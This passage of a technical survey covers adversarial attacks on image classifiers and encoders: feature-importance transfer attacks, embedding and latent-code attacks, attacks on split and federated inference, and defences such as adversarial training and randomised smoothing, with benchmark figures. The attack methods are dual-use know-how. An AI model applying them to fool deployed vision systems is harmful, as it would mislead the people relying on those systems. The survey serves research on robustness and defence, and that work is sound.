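| Attack | Surrogate: Inception v3 | Surrogate: VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.6% | 81.1% |
| NRDM | 60.3% | 72.8% |
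| FDA | 42.4% | 76.7% |
| FIA | 83.5% | 95.6% |

Maximising plain distance transfers better than the output loss when the surrogate is Inception v3 but worse when it is VGG-16, as Zhou and colleagues had found with TAP. Importance weighting transfers better than either from both models. On the surrogate itself, though, the output loss works better, since a large change in the embedding doesn't guarantee a wrong label. On Inception v3, MI-FGSM, which uses the output loss, succeeded every time, compared with 98.3% of the time for FIA, which uses importance weighting, and 90.2% for NRDM, which uses plain distance.

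Much of the later work keeps FIA's weighted sum and looks for better weights. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) objects, in effect, to judging importance by the gradient at a point, and integrates the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x⁰ to x:

A = Σ (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) dα

Here F is the model's output. The attack, NAA, then divides A among the neurons of a layer, and the shares add up to A whichever layer the attacker picks. To see why the path matters, let F(u) = min(u, 1), with u = 2 and a baseline of 0. The gradient at u = 2 is zero, so the input would seem irrelevant from the gradient alone, but the integral attributes to it the full rise in F from 0 to 1.

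### From one step to several

FIA computes Δ once, from the original image, and keeps it fixed. Its loss is therefore linear in the embedding, and the gradient with respect to the embedding is Δ at every iteration. The attack changes the pixels in ten different steps, but every step is meant to move the embedding in the same direction. *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the whole family for this, arguing that earlier feature-level attacks are essentially equivalent to a single step in feature space.

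Their own attack, P2FA, first changes the embedding in several steps guided by feature importance, then looks for pixels that produce the changed embedding. By the first of the three questions, it begins as a direct embedding perturbation, and the second stage turns it into an attack with an image. That stage can succeed only to the extent that some image within the budget has an embedding near the one from the first stage.

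The black-box feature-driven attack (BFA) addresses the fixed weights differently, by computing weights on the intermediate images of an iterative attack to play down features that matter only to the surrogate. Its loss treats positive and negative weights separately.

Wang and colleagues included these attacks in their 2026 benchmark, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The published averages include the surrogate. The last column is calculated from the individual results and leaves it out. RPA is a variant of FIA that blanks out patches of several sizes instead of single pixels.

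| Attack | Published average | Mean of twelve targets |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (baseline) | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| ILA | 37.7% | 34.5% |
| FIA | 38.6% | 36.2% |
| NAA | 40.5% | 36.9% |
| RPA | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| P2FA | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| BFA | 71.6% | 68.9% |

Some of the published averages don't match the individual rates beside them. FIA's thirteen rates average 41.0%, not the published 38.6%, and ILA's average 39.4%, not the published 37.7%. BFA's published average is off by only half a point. With the surrogate left out, FIA leads MI-FGSM by about three points rather than 0.3.

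Either lead is much smaller than the one in 2021. When Wang, Guo and colleagues used ResNet-152 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target, FIA scored 85.3% and MI-FGSM 57.2%. The benchmark used the same target, budget and number of steps, but its surrogate was ResNet-50. There, FIA scored 40.2% and MI-FGSM 37.4%. The choice of layer may matter as well as the surrogate. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the layer, with the middle ones best, and chose theirs partly by results. A poor layer on ResNet-50 could account for much of the drop in FIA's lead, but nobody has shown that it does.

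FIA's gain over MI-FGSM, which is small on average, also depends on the type of network. FIA beats MI-FGSM by 13 points on VGG-16, a convolutional network like the surrogate, but does slightly worse on two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. BFA improves on MI-FGSM for both types, reaching 52.7% on the plain vision transformer, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM. Its gain is much smaller against an adversarially trained network, 44.6% compared with 40.6%. An attack can also get results of this size without using an embedding. MEF, which keeps the output loss and searches for regions where that loss is flat, averages 77.5% in the same benchmark.

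### Moving towards a chosen embedding

An attacker can also pull the embedding towards a particular point e, instead of pushing it away from where it was:

minimise d(g(x + δ), e) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This is the targeted version of a feature-loss attack. The obvious choice for e is the embedding of another image, such as a photograph of an ostrich. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) describes 2019 work that did this at particular layers and found it effective as a targeted transfer attack, though success rates on ImageNet were low.

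CLIP-style models have an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in a shared space. Training makes the vectors for matching pictures and captions point in similar directions. The attacker can therefore also compute e from a sentence, such as "a photo of an ostrich", without needing an ostrich picture, and then maximise the cosine of the angle between g(x + δ) and e.

For a classifier built directly on CLIP, this is almost the same as an ordinary targeted attack. Such a classifier embeds one caption per class, computes the cosine sₖ between the image and each caption k, multiplies it by a constant, and uses the results as logits. Suppose the constant is 100 and the cosines are 0.28 for "cat" and 0.22 for "dog". The logits are then 28 and 22, and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 99.8%. If the attacker raises the dog cosine to 0.29, the label changes, even if the cat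 cosine stays at 0.28.

Targeted cross-entropy would raise the dog cosine and lower the cosines of the competing classes in proportion to their probabilities, whereas embedding matching only raises the dog cosine. This is almost the only difference between the two losses, so the third question, where the attacker measures success, separates them less sharply here than in an ordinary classifier.

The difference is larger when the encoder is part of a larger system. Developers often attach new output layers to a published image encoder, or feed its output to a language model. An attacker who has the encoder but not the rest can still match an embedding, because the loss doesn't involve h. If the image's embedding equalled e exactly, every later layer that uses only that embedding would produce the same output as it does for e. This isn't guaranteed if the match is approximate, or if the attacker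 matches the final embedding but the larger system uses an earlier layer.

### Limiting the activations instead of the pixels

A pixel budget only approximates what people notice. *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2022) introduced D2B, an attack that limits changes inside the network instead. Like PGD, D2B changes pixels by following gradients and measures success with cross-entropy at the output. It has no pixel budget, but it restricts how far each neuron's activation may move at a chosen internal stage.

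They first tried giving every neuron the same limit, which worked badly, because activations have no common scale. A change of 0.5 may be large for one neuron and trivial for another, and even for a single neuron it means more near the middle of the usual range than far out in the tail. They therefore set the limit in quantiles. If C(a) is the share of training images on which the neuron's activation is below a, the new activation a′ must satisfy

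C(a) − q ≤ C(a′) ≤ C(a) + q

with the two ends cut off at 0 and 1. Take a neuron whose activations follow a standard normal distribution, and let q = 0.10. If its activation on the original image is 0, at the 50th percentile, it may move between −0.25 and 0.25. If the activation is 2, at about the 98th percentile, it may fall to 1.16 and rise as far as the distribution goes.

The location of the limit matters as much as its size. In a residual network, each block adds its result to a shortcut that carries the input past it. When Xu and colleagues constrained only the main path, the attack made large changes along the shortcut and the images looked unnatural. The limit therefore has to cover every path from the network's input to its output. Placing it just after a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, also worked poorly because the differences between negative values are lost there. Placing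 it just before the ReLU gave much cleaner images.

D2B changes pixels much more than PGD normally does. In one illustration from Xu and colleagues, D2B's largest change was 58 brightness steps, compared with 16 for BIM at a budget where people could see the noise. D2B's changes mostly followed shapes and patterns already in the picture. They report a 95% success rate with images that people could not easily tell from the originals when they had only a short time to look.

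They also report that existing adversarial training has little effect on D2B, but that training addresses a different threat model. A network trained to withstand changes of a few brightness steps won't necessarily withstand changes of 58. The result therefore shows that a pixel budget leaves out perturbations that people may miss, not that the training failed at its own task. D2B's limit is also soft, because the loss penalises leaving the permitted range but doesn't prevent it.

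### Searching a generator's latent code

A generative model's decoder D turns a latent code z into an image. A latent-code attack optimises z:

minimise Lₐ(f(D(z))) + λ · d(D(z), x)

Lₐ is small when the classifier makes the mistake the attacker wants, and the second term keeps the result close to the original. The attack proceeds in a loop:

1. Find a starting code z₀ for which D(z₀) resembles x.
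2. Decode the current code into an image and run the classifier on it.
3. Backpropagate the loss through the classifier to the pixels, and on through the decoder to z.
4. Take a step in z, and return to step 2 until the label changes.

The classifier never sees z, and its own embedding plays no part unless the attacker adds a feature loss.

The type of generator mainly affects the first step. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that gives z₀ in one pass. A generative adversarial network (GAN) usually has only a decoder, so the attacker must either search for a code that reproduces x or start from a random code instead. In 2022, Xu and colleagues considered producing high-fidelity, content-preserving adversarial examples with GANs still an open problem. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many steps. The attacker can run this process backwards to get an intermediate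 noisy version of x, alter that, and denoise it again, but backpropagating through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory and computation.

An attacker who perturbs an image's code can produce only images that the decoder can output, a restriction that no pixel norm imposes. The autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, makes each side of the image eight times smaller and keeps four numbers per position, so it reduces the 150,528 numbers of a 224 × 224 image to a code of 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136. All decoded images therefore lie on a surface of at most 3,136 dimensions, and the decoder is trained to make them look like photographs, so the attacker mostly cannot produce pixel-by-pixel static.

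The same restriction makes a pixel budget hard to meet, because the decoder rarely reproduces x exactly. If D(z₀) is off by 20 brightness steps at a single pixel, the attack has exceeded a budget of 16 before making any change. Attackers can instead add the decoded difference to the original, x′ = x + D(z) − D(z₀), and clip it to the budget. Clipping restores the pixel guarantee but moves the image outside the set the decoder can produce. An attack that skips the budget has to report another measure of similarity, so its success rate isn't comparable with PGD's.

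*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses latent codes in transfer attacks. *Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2025) attacks a diffusion model that edits pictures, rather than a classifier. Its feature loss disrupts the internal representations of the model's denoising network, and its search over latent codes keeps the altered picture looking natural.

### Attacks that train a generator

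Wang and colleagues' benchmark has a category of "generation-based" attacks, which sounds like the same family but mostly isn't. Five of its seven attacks had these averages:

| Attack | Average | Role of the generator |
|---|---|---|
| LTP | 75.1% | a trained network outputs the perturbation; its training loss is feature distance |
| CDTP | 69.6% | a trained network outputs the perturbation; its training loss uses the output |
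| DSVA | 58.5% | a trained network, with a loss on the features of two self-supervised encoders |
| DiffAttack | 48.2% | a diffusion model, whose latent space the attack searches |
| FAP | 42.9% | the attack optimises selected frequencies of the perturbation |

LTP, CDTP and DSVA optimise the weights of a generator during training. The trained generator can then attack a new image in one pass, without searching or computing gradients. Only DiffAttack searches for a latent code for each image. FAP optimises the perturbation itself, in frequencies instead of pixels.

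LTP scores best in this category. It is also a feature-loss attack, because it trains its generator to maximise the distance between the feature maps of the original and altered images. NRDM maximises such a distance separately for each image. LTP's generator must work across a whole training set, so it can't rely on quirks of a single image. That may help its perturbations transfer, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect. DiffAttack scores lower partly because it gives up some success on other models to make its changes harder to see.

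### Noise in the embedding, and a hard case

Direct embedding perturbation replaces h(g(x)) with h(g(x) + η) and optimises η under a limit such as ‖η‖₂ ≤ ε. It is easy to compute because the attacker needs gradients only for h, the last part of the network. But it is much less plausible as a threat, because someone has to insert η into a running model. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024), which concerns attacks on training data, rejects altered features as a viable attack for this reason and uses them only as an intermediate step towards altered images.

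*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents FAUG, a feature augmentation attack that superficially resembles the attacks in this family. At every iteration, FAUG adds random Gaussian noise η to the surrogate's features at one layer, computes the gradient of the cross-entropy L(h(g(xₜ) + η), y) with respect to the pixels, and updates the image by MI-FGSM.

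On all three questions, FAUG belongs in the same row as PGD and MI-FGSM, despite the "feature" in its name. It optimises the pixels, limits the change to each pixel to 16 brightness steps, and measures success at the output. It draws the noise η at random rather than optimising it, and adds it only inside the surrogate. The target receives an ordinary image and computes an ordinary embedding.

The noise varies the gradient so that the perturbation doesn't overfit one surrogate. Wang, Yao and colleagues measured a success rate on unseen models of 60.0% for FAUG and 52.4% for MI-FGSM, averaged over eight surrogates. FAUG also improved the success rate in the 2026 benchmark, from 38.3% to 49.2%. Adding it to four stronger attacks raised their success rates by only about two percentage points on average.

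Its results depend heavily on which layer the noise is added to. On ResNet-50, success on unseen models was highest with noise at the first convolution, at 61.9%, and fell as low as 46.6% at other layers, well below MI-FGSM's 55.6%. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise to features this close to the input resembles altering the image before the network sees it, which several older attacks do. The distribution of the noise hardly mattered, as uniform noise gave 61.2%. Randomly switching features off instead gave 56.2%.

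Wang and colleagues' benchmark lists FAUG under "model-related" attacks and ILPD under "advanced objective functions". ILPD mixes the original image's features into the altered image's as the surrogate computes them. These categories separate two similar attacks, since both intervene in the surrogate's forward pass and keep the pixels as the variable. The three questions don't distinguish FAUG, ILPD and MI-FGSM from one another, because none of them covers how the attacker computes the gradient.

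## When pixel changes can produce an embedding change

A network computes its embedding from the pixels, so any pixel perturbation δ can also be written as an embedding change, δz = g(x + δ) − g(x). But often no allowed pixel perturbation produces a given embedding change, because the one required is far over the budget or doesn't exist.

### The Jacobian and the reachable set

For a small perturbation,

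δz ≈ J δ

where J is the encoder's Jacobian, a matrix with one row per embedding entry and one column per pixel value. Each number in it is the rate at which one entry changes with one pixel value.

Pixel changes and embedding changes can't correspond one to one when the image and the embedding have different numbers of dimensions. Suppose an early layer turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 64 channels of 32 × 32, or 65,536 numbers. Small pixel changes can move this embedding in at most 3,072 independent directions, which leaves at least 62,464 that they can't produce. If a later layer outputs only 512 numbers, at least 2,560 independent directions of pixel change leave that layer's embedding unchanged, to a first approximation.

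The reachable set contains the embeddings that images within the budget can produce:

R(x) = { g(x + δ) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1 }

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) defined this set for a network's final scores and called it the adversarial polytope.

Suppose an image has two pixels, both 0.5, and the encoder is z = (2x₁, 0.1x₂). The embedding is (1, 0.05). With a pixel budget of 0.1, z₁ can move by 0.2 either way and z₂ by 0.01, so the reachable set is a long, thin box. An embedding change of (0, 0.2) would need x₂ to change by 2, which would put it outside the valid pixel range.

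We can now add an output layer that is right whenever the score 0.15 − z₂ is positive. The score starts at 0.10. An attacker who can move each embedding entry by 0.2 can lower it to −0.10 and fool the classifier. A pixel attacker can lower it only to 0.09, and even setting x₂ to its maximum of 1 would leave it at 0.05, so no image fools this classifier. If the score is 1.1 − z₁ instead, it also starts at 0.10, and the embedding attacker can also lower it to −0.10, but now a pixel attacker can do the same by raising x₁ to 0.6. The embedding test gives the same result for both classifiers, although a pixel attacker can fool only the second.

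Real encoders mix the pixels, so the reachable set is slanted. With z = (x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 0.9x₂) and the same budget, the first entry can move by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 0.19, but both always change by nearly the same amount. Raising the first by 0.2 while lowering the second by 0.19 would take pixel changes of −3.7 and 3.9. Limiting each entry separately therefore allows many embedding changes that no pixel change within the budget can produce, even when each limit is exactly right.

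The mismatch also affects attacks that change pixels but limit how much the embedding changes. In the first encoder, a limit of 0.01 on every embedding entry allows x₁ to change by 0.005 and x₂ by 0.1. The uniform limit that Xu and colleagues tried before D2B had the same problem.

The reachable set can be large in some directions. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) examined three methods that add faint noise to pictures to stop diffusion models from imitating them. With both spaces normalised, the encoder's output could move ten times as far as the pixels. This matches the behaviour of z₁ in the first encoder, but it doesn't show that the output can move as far in every direction.

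### An implication that runs one way

An encoder is L-Lipschitz if ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for all images and perturbations. It follows that

‖δ‖ ≤ ε implies ‖δz‖ ≤ Lε

so the ball of radius Lε around g(x) contains the whole reachable set. If the output layer gives the right label everywhere in the ball, no pixel perturbation within ε can fool the classifier. But the ball usually contains other points too, and a wrong label at one of those tells us nothing about images. In the first encoder, L is 2 when the largest entry measures size, and the "ball" is a square extending 0.2 each way. Its area is twenty times that of the reachable box.

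*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) proved a more general version. Its application was Android malware, where an attacker has to turn altered features back into a working app. An attack with a real object can succeed only if there is a successful attack on the features. A successful attack on the features is sufficient if the attacker can also build a real object for every allowed feature change. Images meet this condition when the features are pixels, because the attacker can set each pixel independently, but generally not when the features are an embedding. In the two-pixel example, an attacker who wants to move the embedding by (0.2, 0.2) can only move it by (0.2, 0.01). The paper calls such leftover differences side-effect features.

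The guarantee is useful only if L is reasonably small. The layer-by-layer limits that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet multiply to nearly 800,000, and an L that large would give a ball that includes almost any embedding. Wong and Kolter found that limits of this kind are looser than the region they computed around the reachable set, typically by many orders of magnitude.

Their region also includes some unreachable points, though far fewer. If a ReLU unit's input lies between −1 and 1, for example, its output at 0 is 0, but the region includes outputs up to 0.5 because it replaces the bent line of the ReLU with the triangle above it. This makes the region convex and the worst case easy to bound. If no point in the region changes the label, no image within the budget does either. If some point does change it, the image may still be safe, because that point may be unreachable.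 Wong and Kolter used this region to train a digit classifier with a proven error below 5.8% at ε = 0.1.

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, attacked both the pixels and the embeddings of networks trained to withstand PGD. To set an embedding budget for a layer, they attacked the pixels, recorded the largest movement of any entry in that layer, and averaged this over the test images. They then ran PGD on the embedding, with a limit on each entry proportional to that average. The networks were less robust to this attack on their later layers than to pixel attacks, and Kumari and colleagues concluded that the inner layers were highly vulnerable. But this budget gives every entry the same limit and lets the entries move in any combination, so much of the damage may come from embeddings that no image within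 the pixel budget can produce.

Their next experiment supports the same conclusion. Much as P2FA did later, they looked for a damaging embedding change and then searched for the pixels that came closest to producing it. They repeated these two steps several times. The table gives robust accuracy under this attack and under PGD.

| Images | Latent attack of Kumari and colleagues | PGD |
|---|---|---|
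| CIFAR-10 | 47.46% | 47.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.87% | 23.01% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.78% | 92.52% |

Once the attack had to produce an image, it did about as well as PGD on two datasets and slightly better on the third. A poor search for the pixels could also explain this, so the result doesn't prove that pixel changes couldn't produce the damaging embeddings.

### Who can change an embedding directly

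An attacker can change the embedding directly, without changing the image, only if the embedding travels outside the model or the attacker runs part of the model. The embedding travels outside the model in split inference, where a phone or camera runs the early layers and sends the embedding to a server that runs the rest. But much of the security research on split inference is about privacy. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) considers eavesdroppers and curious servers that try to reconstruct the user's picture from the embedding. *Position Matters* (2026) also assumes a curious server, which reads the embedding but doesn't alter it. Neither paper is evidence that an attacker can add noise to the embedding.

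*Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can change embeddings directly. In vertical federated learning, several clients hold different data about the same case. Each runs its own encoder and sends an embedding to a server, which combines the embeddings into a prediction. The attacker intercepts some of these embeddings and adds noise to them. It doesn't know the server's model, so it estimates gradients from up to 2,000 queries per case. By default, it may change each entry by up to 30% of the range between the smallest and largest entries, and the altered embedding doesn't have to match any image. Across six datasets, including CIFAR-10 with each picture divided among eight clients, targeted attacks succeeded 38% to 99% of the time.

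The most effective defence they tested was an autoencoder, trained on clean embeddings, that rebuilds each embedding before the server uses it. On pictures of clothing, it reduced the success of untargeted attacks by 35–72%, while two defences based on randomness barely helped. We would expect this if many of the altered embeddings were far from any that real inputs produce. Such a defence might have much less to correct if the attacker could change only the images.

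Authenticating the messages would stop an interceptor, but not a dishonest client. In *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), the attacker is a client that adds noise to both its data and its encoder, then sends the resulting embedding. Because this attacker can replace the encoder, it isn't limited to embeddings the honest encoder can produce.

Some proposed radio systems encode a picture as a short vector, transmit it, and rebuild the picture at the other end for a classifier. In *Is Semantic Communications Secure?*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022) attacked a system of this kind that sent pictures of handwritten digits. They altered the picture before it was encoded and transmitted a signal that interfered with the encoded vector. Each attack worked alone, but combining them worked best. Ordinary jamming with random noise needed far more power.

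*TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) sets budgets in different units for its two attacks. The picture attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, while the radio attacker has a limit on average transmitted power. The system sends two encoded versions of each picture. Altering the picture affects both versions, but a radio attacker can disturb just one. This matters to the defence because the receiver treats unusual disagreement between the versions as a sign of corruption. The radio attacks were simulated, not transmitted over the air.

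Someone training a network also has access to every layer and may add noise to an embedding during training. The noise is useful if the trained network does better on images, even if no image could have produced it.

### The images a decoder can produce

A latent-code attack always ends with an image, so it has no unreachable embeddings to worry about. Its limit is on the images themselves. Čermák and Adam (2022), in *Adversarial Examples by Perturbing High-level Features in Intermediate Decoder Layers*, split the decoder into two parts, D₁ and D₂, and add the perturbation p between them:

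x′ = D₂(D₁(z₀) + p)

The perturbation p changes the latent code if D₁ does nothing, and the pixels if D₂ does nothing. They note that the formula covers both kinds of attack, but this doesn't make the two equivalent. Any image that can be produced by changing the latent code can also be produced by a change at a later layer, and changing the pixels can produce any image at all. Moving the split towards the pixels therefore never shrinks the set of images an attack can produce, and usually adds many. In their experiments on digits, Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack found smaller ℓ2 perturbations, which they attribute to the attack not being constrained by the decoder.

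The decoder also changes the picture before any attack begins. *Latent Transfer Attack* reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a measure of similarity based on squared error) of 25.98 decibels for photographs passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder with no attack. That corresponds to a typical error of nearly 13 brightness steps per pixel value. These unattacked reconstructions counted as successful attacks 10.2% of the time.

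The attack has a nominal budget of 16 steps and penalises decoded pixels that exceed it. Clipping the latent code wouldn't enforce the budget, because no limit on the code corresponds to a limit on the pixels. An image with every pixel value within 16 steps of the original has a PSNR of at least 24.05 decibels, but the attack's images average 22.26, so at least some of them exceed the budget despite the penalty. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack's average success rate was 89.9%, compared with 83.4% for P2FA, but part of that lead may come from larger perturbations.

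An attack whose title or abstract emphasises latent space can still constrain pixel changes. Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, propose to bypass the pixel space and do without a noise margin. Their generator still outputs an image, and they replace the fixed pixel budget with a training penalty on the pixel difference from the original, weighted nine times as heavily as the term for fooling the classifier. The classifier is trained alongside the generator, with a loss that falls when it gives generated images the attacker's label. The reported targeted success rates, 92.86% on digits and 85.74% on CIFAR-10, are therefore weak evidence about attacks on a classifier that someone else has trained and fixed.

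### When only the coordinates change

Two attacks solve the same problem if they allow the same final images and use the same definition of success. Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution meets this condition because every image with pixel values strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one value of w, the variable the attack optimises. Optimising the frequencies of a perturbation also meets it, if the attack keeps all the frequencies and the original limit on pixel changes. Optimising Stable Diffusion's latent code does not, because the code has far too few numbers to describe every small change to an image.

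A change of coordinates can still affect the result because gradient steps depend on the coordinates. In the two-pixel encoder, x₁ = z₁/2 and x₂ = 10z₂. Taking a gradient step in z and converting it back to pixels multiplies the usual step in x₁ by 0.25 and the usual step in x₂ by 100. If the searches over z and over pixels both enforce the pixel budget, they have the same best answer, but after ten steps they may have reached very different images. More steps or a better optimiser can remove that difference, but they can't make a decoder output an image outside its range.

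By this test, the latent attack of Kumari and colleagues poses the same problem as PGD, even though half of its computation takes place in an embedding. It must produce an image within the same pixel budget, and it succeeds only if the classifier misclassifies that image.

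## Defences that alter or add noise to pixels

Adversarial training, input rounding, randomised smoothing and purification all change pixels or add noise to them. Papers often describe these defences in similar words, but they differ in when the change happens, what produces it and what it guarantees.

| Defence | When the pixels change | What changes them | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | during training only | an attack such as PGD | none for most deep networks |
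| Rounding and similar transformations | at every prediction | a fixed or random rule | almost none |
| Randomised smoothing | at every prediction, on many copies | Gaussian noise | a fixed label within an ℓ2 radius |
| Purification | at every prediction | usually Gaussian noise, then a generative model | none in its usual form |

### Training on worst-case noise

The min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues is also a recipe for training. For each batch of images, the developer:

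1. runs PGD against the current network to find a perturbation for each image;
2. computes the loss on the perturbed images, keeping the original labels;
3. updates the network's parameters to reduce that loss.

The update changes the network's parameters, so the next batch needs perturbations computed against the new ones. After training, the network classifies images without adding noise to them.

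In the earlier example of a linear classifier, worst-case noise could lower the score from 0.5 to −0.46. This raises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), from 0.47 to 0.95. The drop in score is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, so training can reduce the loss on the perturbed image by raising the original score or by shrinking the weights. Shrinking the weights discourages reliance on thousands of weak clues that an attacker can reverse together.

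For a deep network, PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee robustness. The robustness is also specific to the threat model used in training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained on different kinds of perturbation. A network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations had 49.0% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, but 19.2% against ℓ2 attacks of length 1. It had 4.8% against StAdv, an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. A network trained on StAdv had 53.9% against StAdv and 0.1% against the ℓ∞ attack.

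Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because k steps of PGD add k forward and backward passes to the one that updates the parameters. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested an ImageNet network that had been trained on 128 GPUs with 30 PGD steps, which takes about 31 times the usual computation per batch. Without any attack, the network misclassified 22.2% of 5,000 images selected so that four ordinary networks all classified them correctly.

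Adversarially trained networks nevertheless hold the top places on RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the best adversarially trained network in Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) scored 66.56%, while the best model in Bunzel's 2026 study scored 75.28%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the best adversarially trained network in the 2022 comparison by Nie and colleagues scored 39.25%, below Bunzel's average of 46.69%.

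### Rounding and transforming the input

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2018, removes detail that an attacker could use. One version reduces the number of brightness levels. With b bits per value, it replaces each value x by

q(x) = round((2ᵇ − 1) · x) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Two bits leave four brightness levels: 0, 85, 170 and 255 on the usual scale. A value of 100 rounds to 85, and still does after any change of up to eight steps. A value of 124 also rounds to 85, but if an attacker raises it to 132 it rounds to 170, so rounding magnifies a change of 8 into one of 85. If brightness values were evenly spread, an attacker limited to eight steps could push about 19% of them across a boundary. The rounded image is certain to stay the same only if no value is that close to a boundary, which almost never happens in an image with thousands of values.

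Feature squeezing can also detect adversarial images. The defender runs the network on the image before and after squeezing, and rejects the image if the two outputs differ too much.

Thermometer encoding, another form of discretisation, replaces each pixel value with a row of bits. With ten levels, 0.37 becomes three ones followed by seven zeros. The network learns from these rows instead of ordinary pixels. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) lists thermometer encoding among the defences vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

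Rounding has zero gradient between boundaries, which is a simple case of gradient masking. The attacker can get around it with a method called BPDA, which computes gradients as if the transformation returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA works well against blurring and JPEG compression because they barely change a clean image, so this assumption is nearly true.

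These transformations need almost no computation. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, two-bit rounding caused errors on 10.9% of unattacked images, and random resizing and padding caused errors on 5.9%. Neither gave much protection at ℓ∞ 16/255. PGD images computed on an undefended ResNet-50 succeeded 100% of the time against rounding and 98.2% against resizing and padding. The same images fooled an undefended DenseNet-121 only 79.6% of the time, so the classifier behind the transformations was probably the ResNet-50 itself, which would make this a harder test for the defences than an ordinary transfer attack.

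### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier f with a vote. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Suppose that class A gets at least a share p_A of the votes and every other class at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g still returns A for every perturbation shorter, in ℓ2, than

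R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 about 90% of the time.

The proof compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of x + δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the two distributions overlap heavily, so the share of copies that f assigns to each class can't differ much between them. In the worst case, f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. The perturbation then lowers A's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The two shares are equal when ‖δ‖₂ = R.

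With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

A perturbation of length 0.5 could reduce A's share from 90% to no less than 61%, so A would still win. A perturbation of length 0.64 could tie the vote. The result holds for any classifier f and any attack, including attacks not yet invented.

The defender can only estimate p_A from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence. If f classifies all n copies as A, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For σ = 0.5, 100 such copies give p_A ≥ 0.933 and a radius of 0.75, while 100,000 give a radius of about 1.9. A large radius therefore requires running f thousands of times on a single image, which is why Kassis and colleagues call certification computationally prohibitive.

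The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. It applies to the vote, not to f on a single image, and covers only ℓ2 perturbations shorter than R. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, well outside a radius of 0.64. That radius guarantees protection against ℓ∞ changes of just under three brightness steps per value on CIFAR-10, and less than half a step on a 224 × 224 image. A small rotation or shift that a person would hardly notice usually falls outside the radius too, because it can change many pixels by large amounts.

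A larger σ increases the radius only if f can still recognise the noisier copies. If doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 lowered p_A to 0.74 and raised p_B to 0.26, the radius would still be 0.64. Even at σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of half the full brightness range, so developers train f on noisy images, which lowers its accuracy on clean ones. The guarantee comes from the vote, not from the training noise, which is random like the noise that did so little for the digit classifiers of Goodfellow and colleagues.

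### Purification by a diffusion model

Purification is meant to turn an adversarial image back into a clean one before it reaches the classifier. Early versions used GANs and other generative models. DiffPure (Nie et al.) uses a diffusion model pretrained on similar images and works with any existing classifier.

DiffPure first adds noise to the adversarial image xₐ:

x(t*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · η

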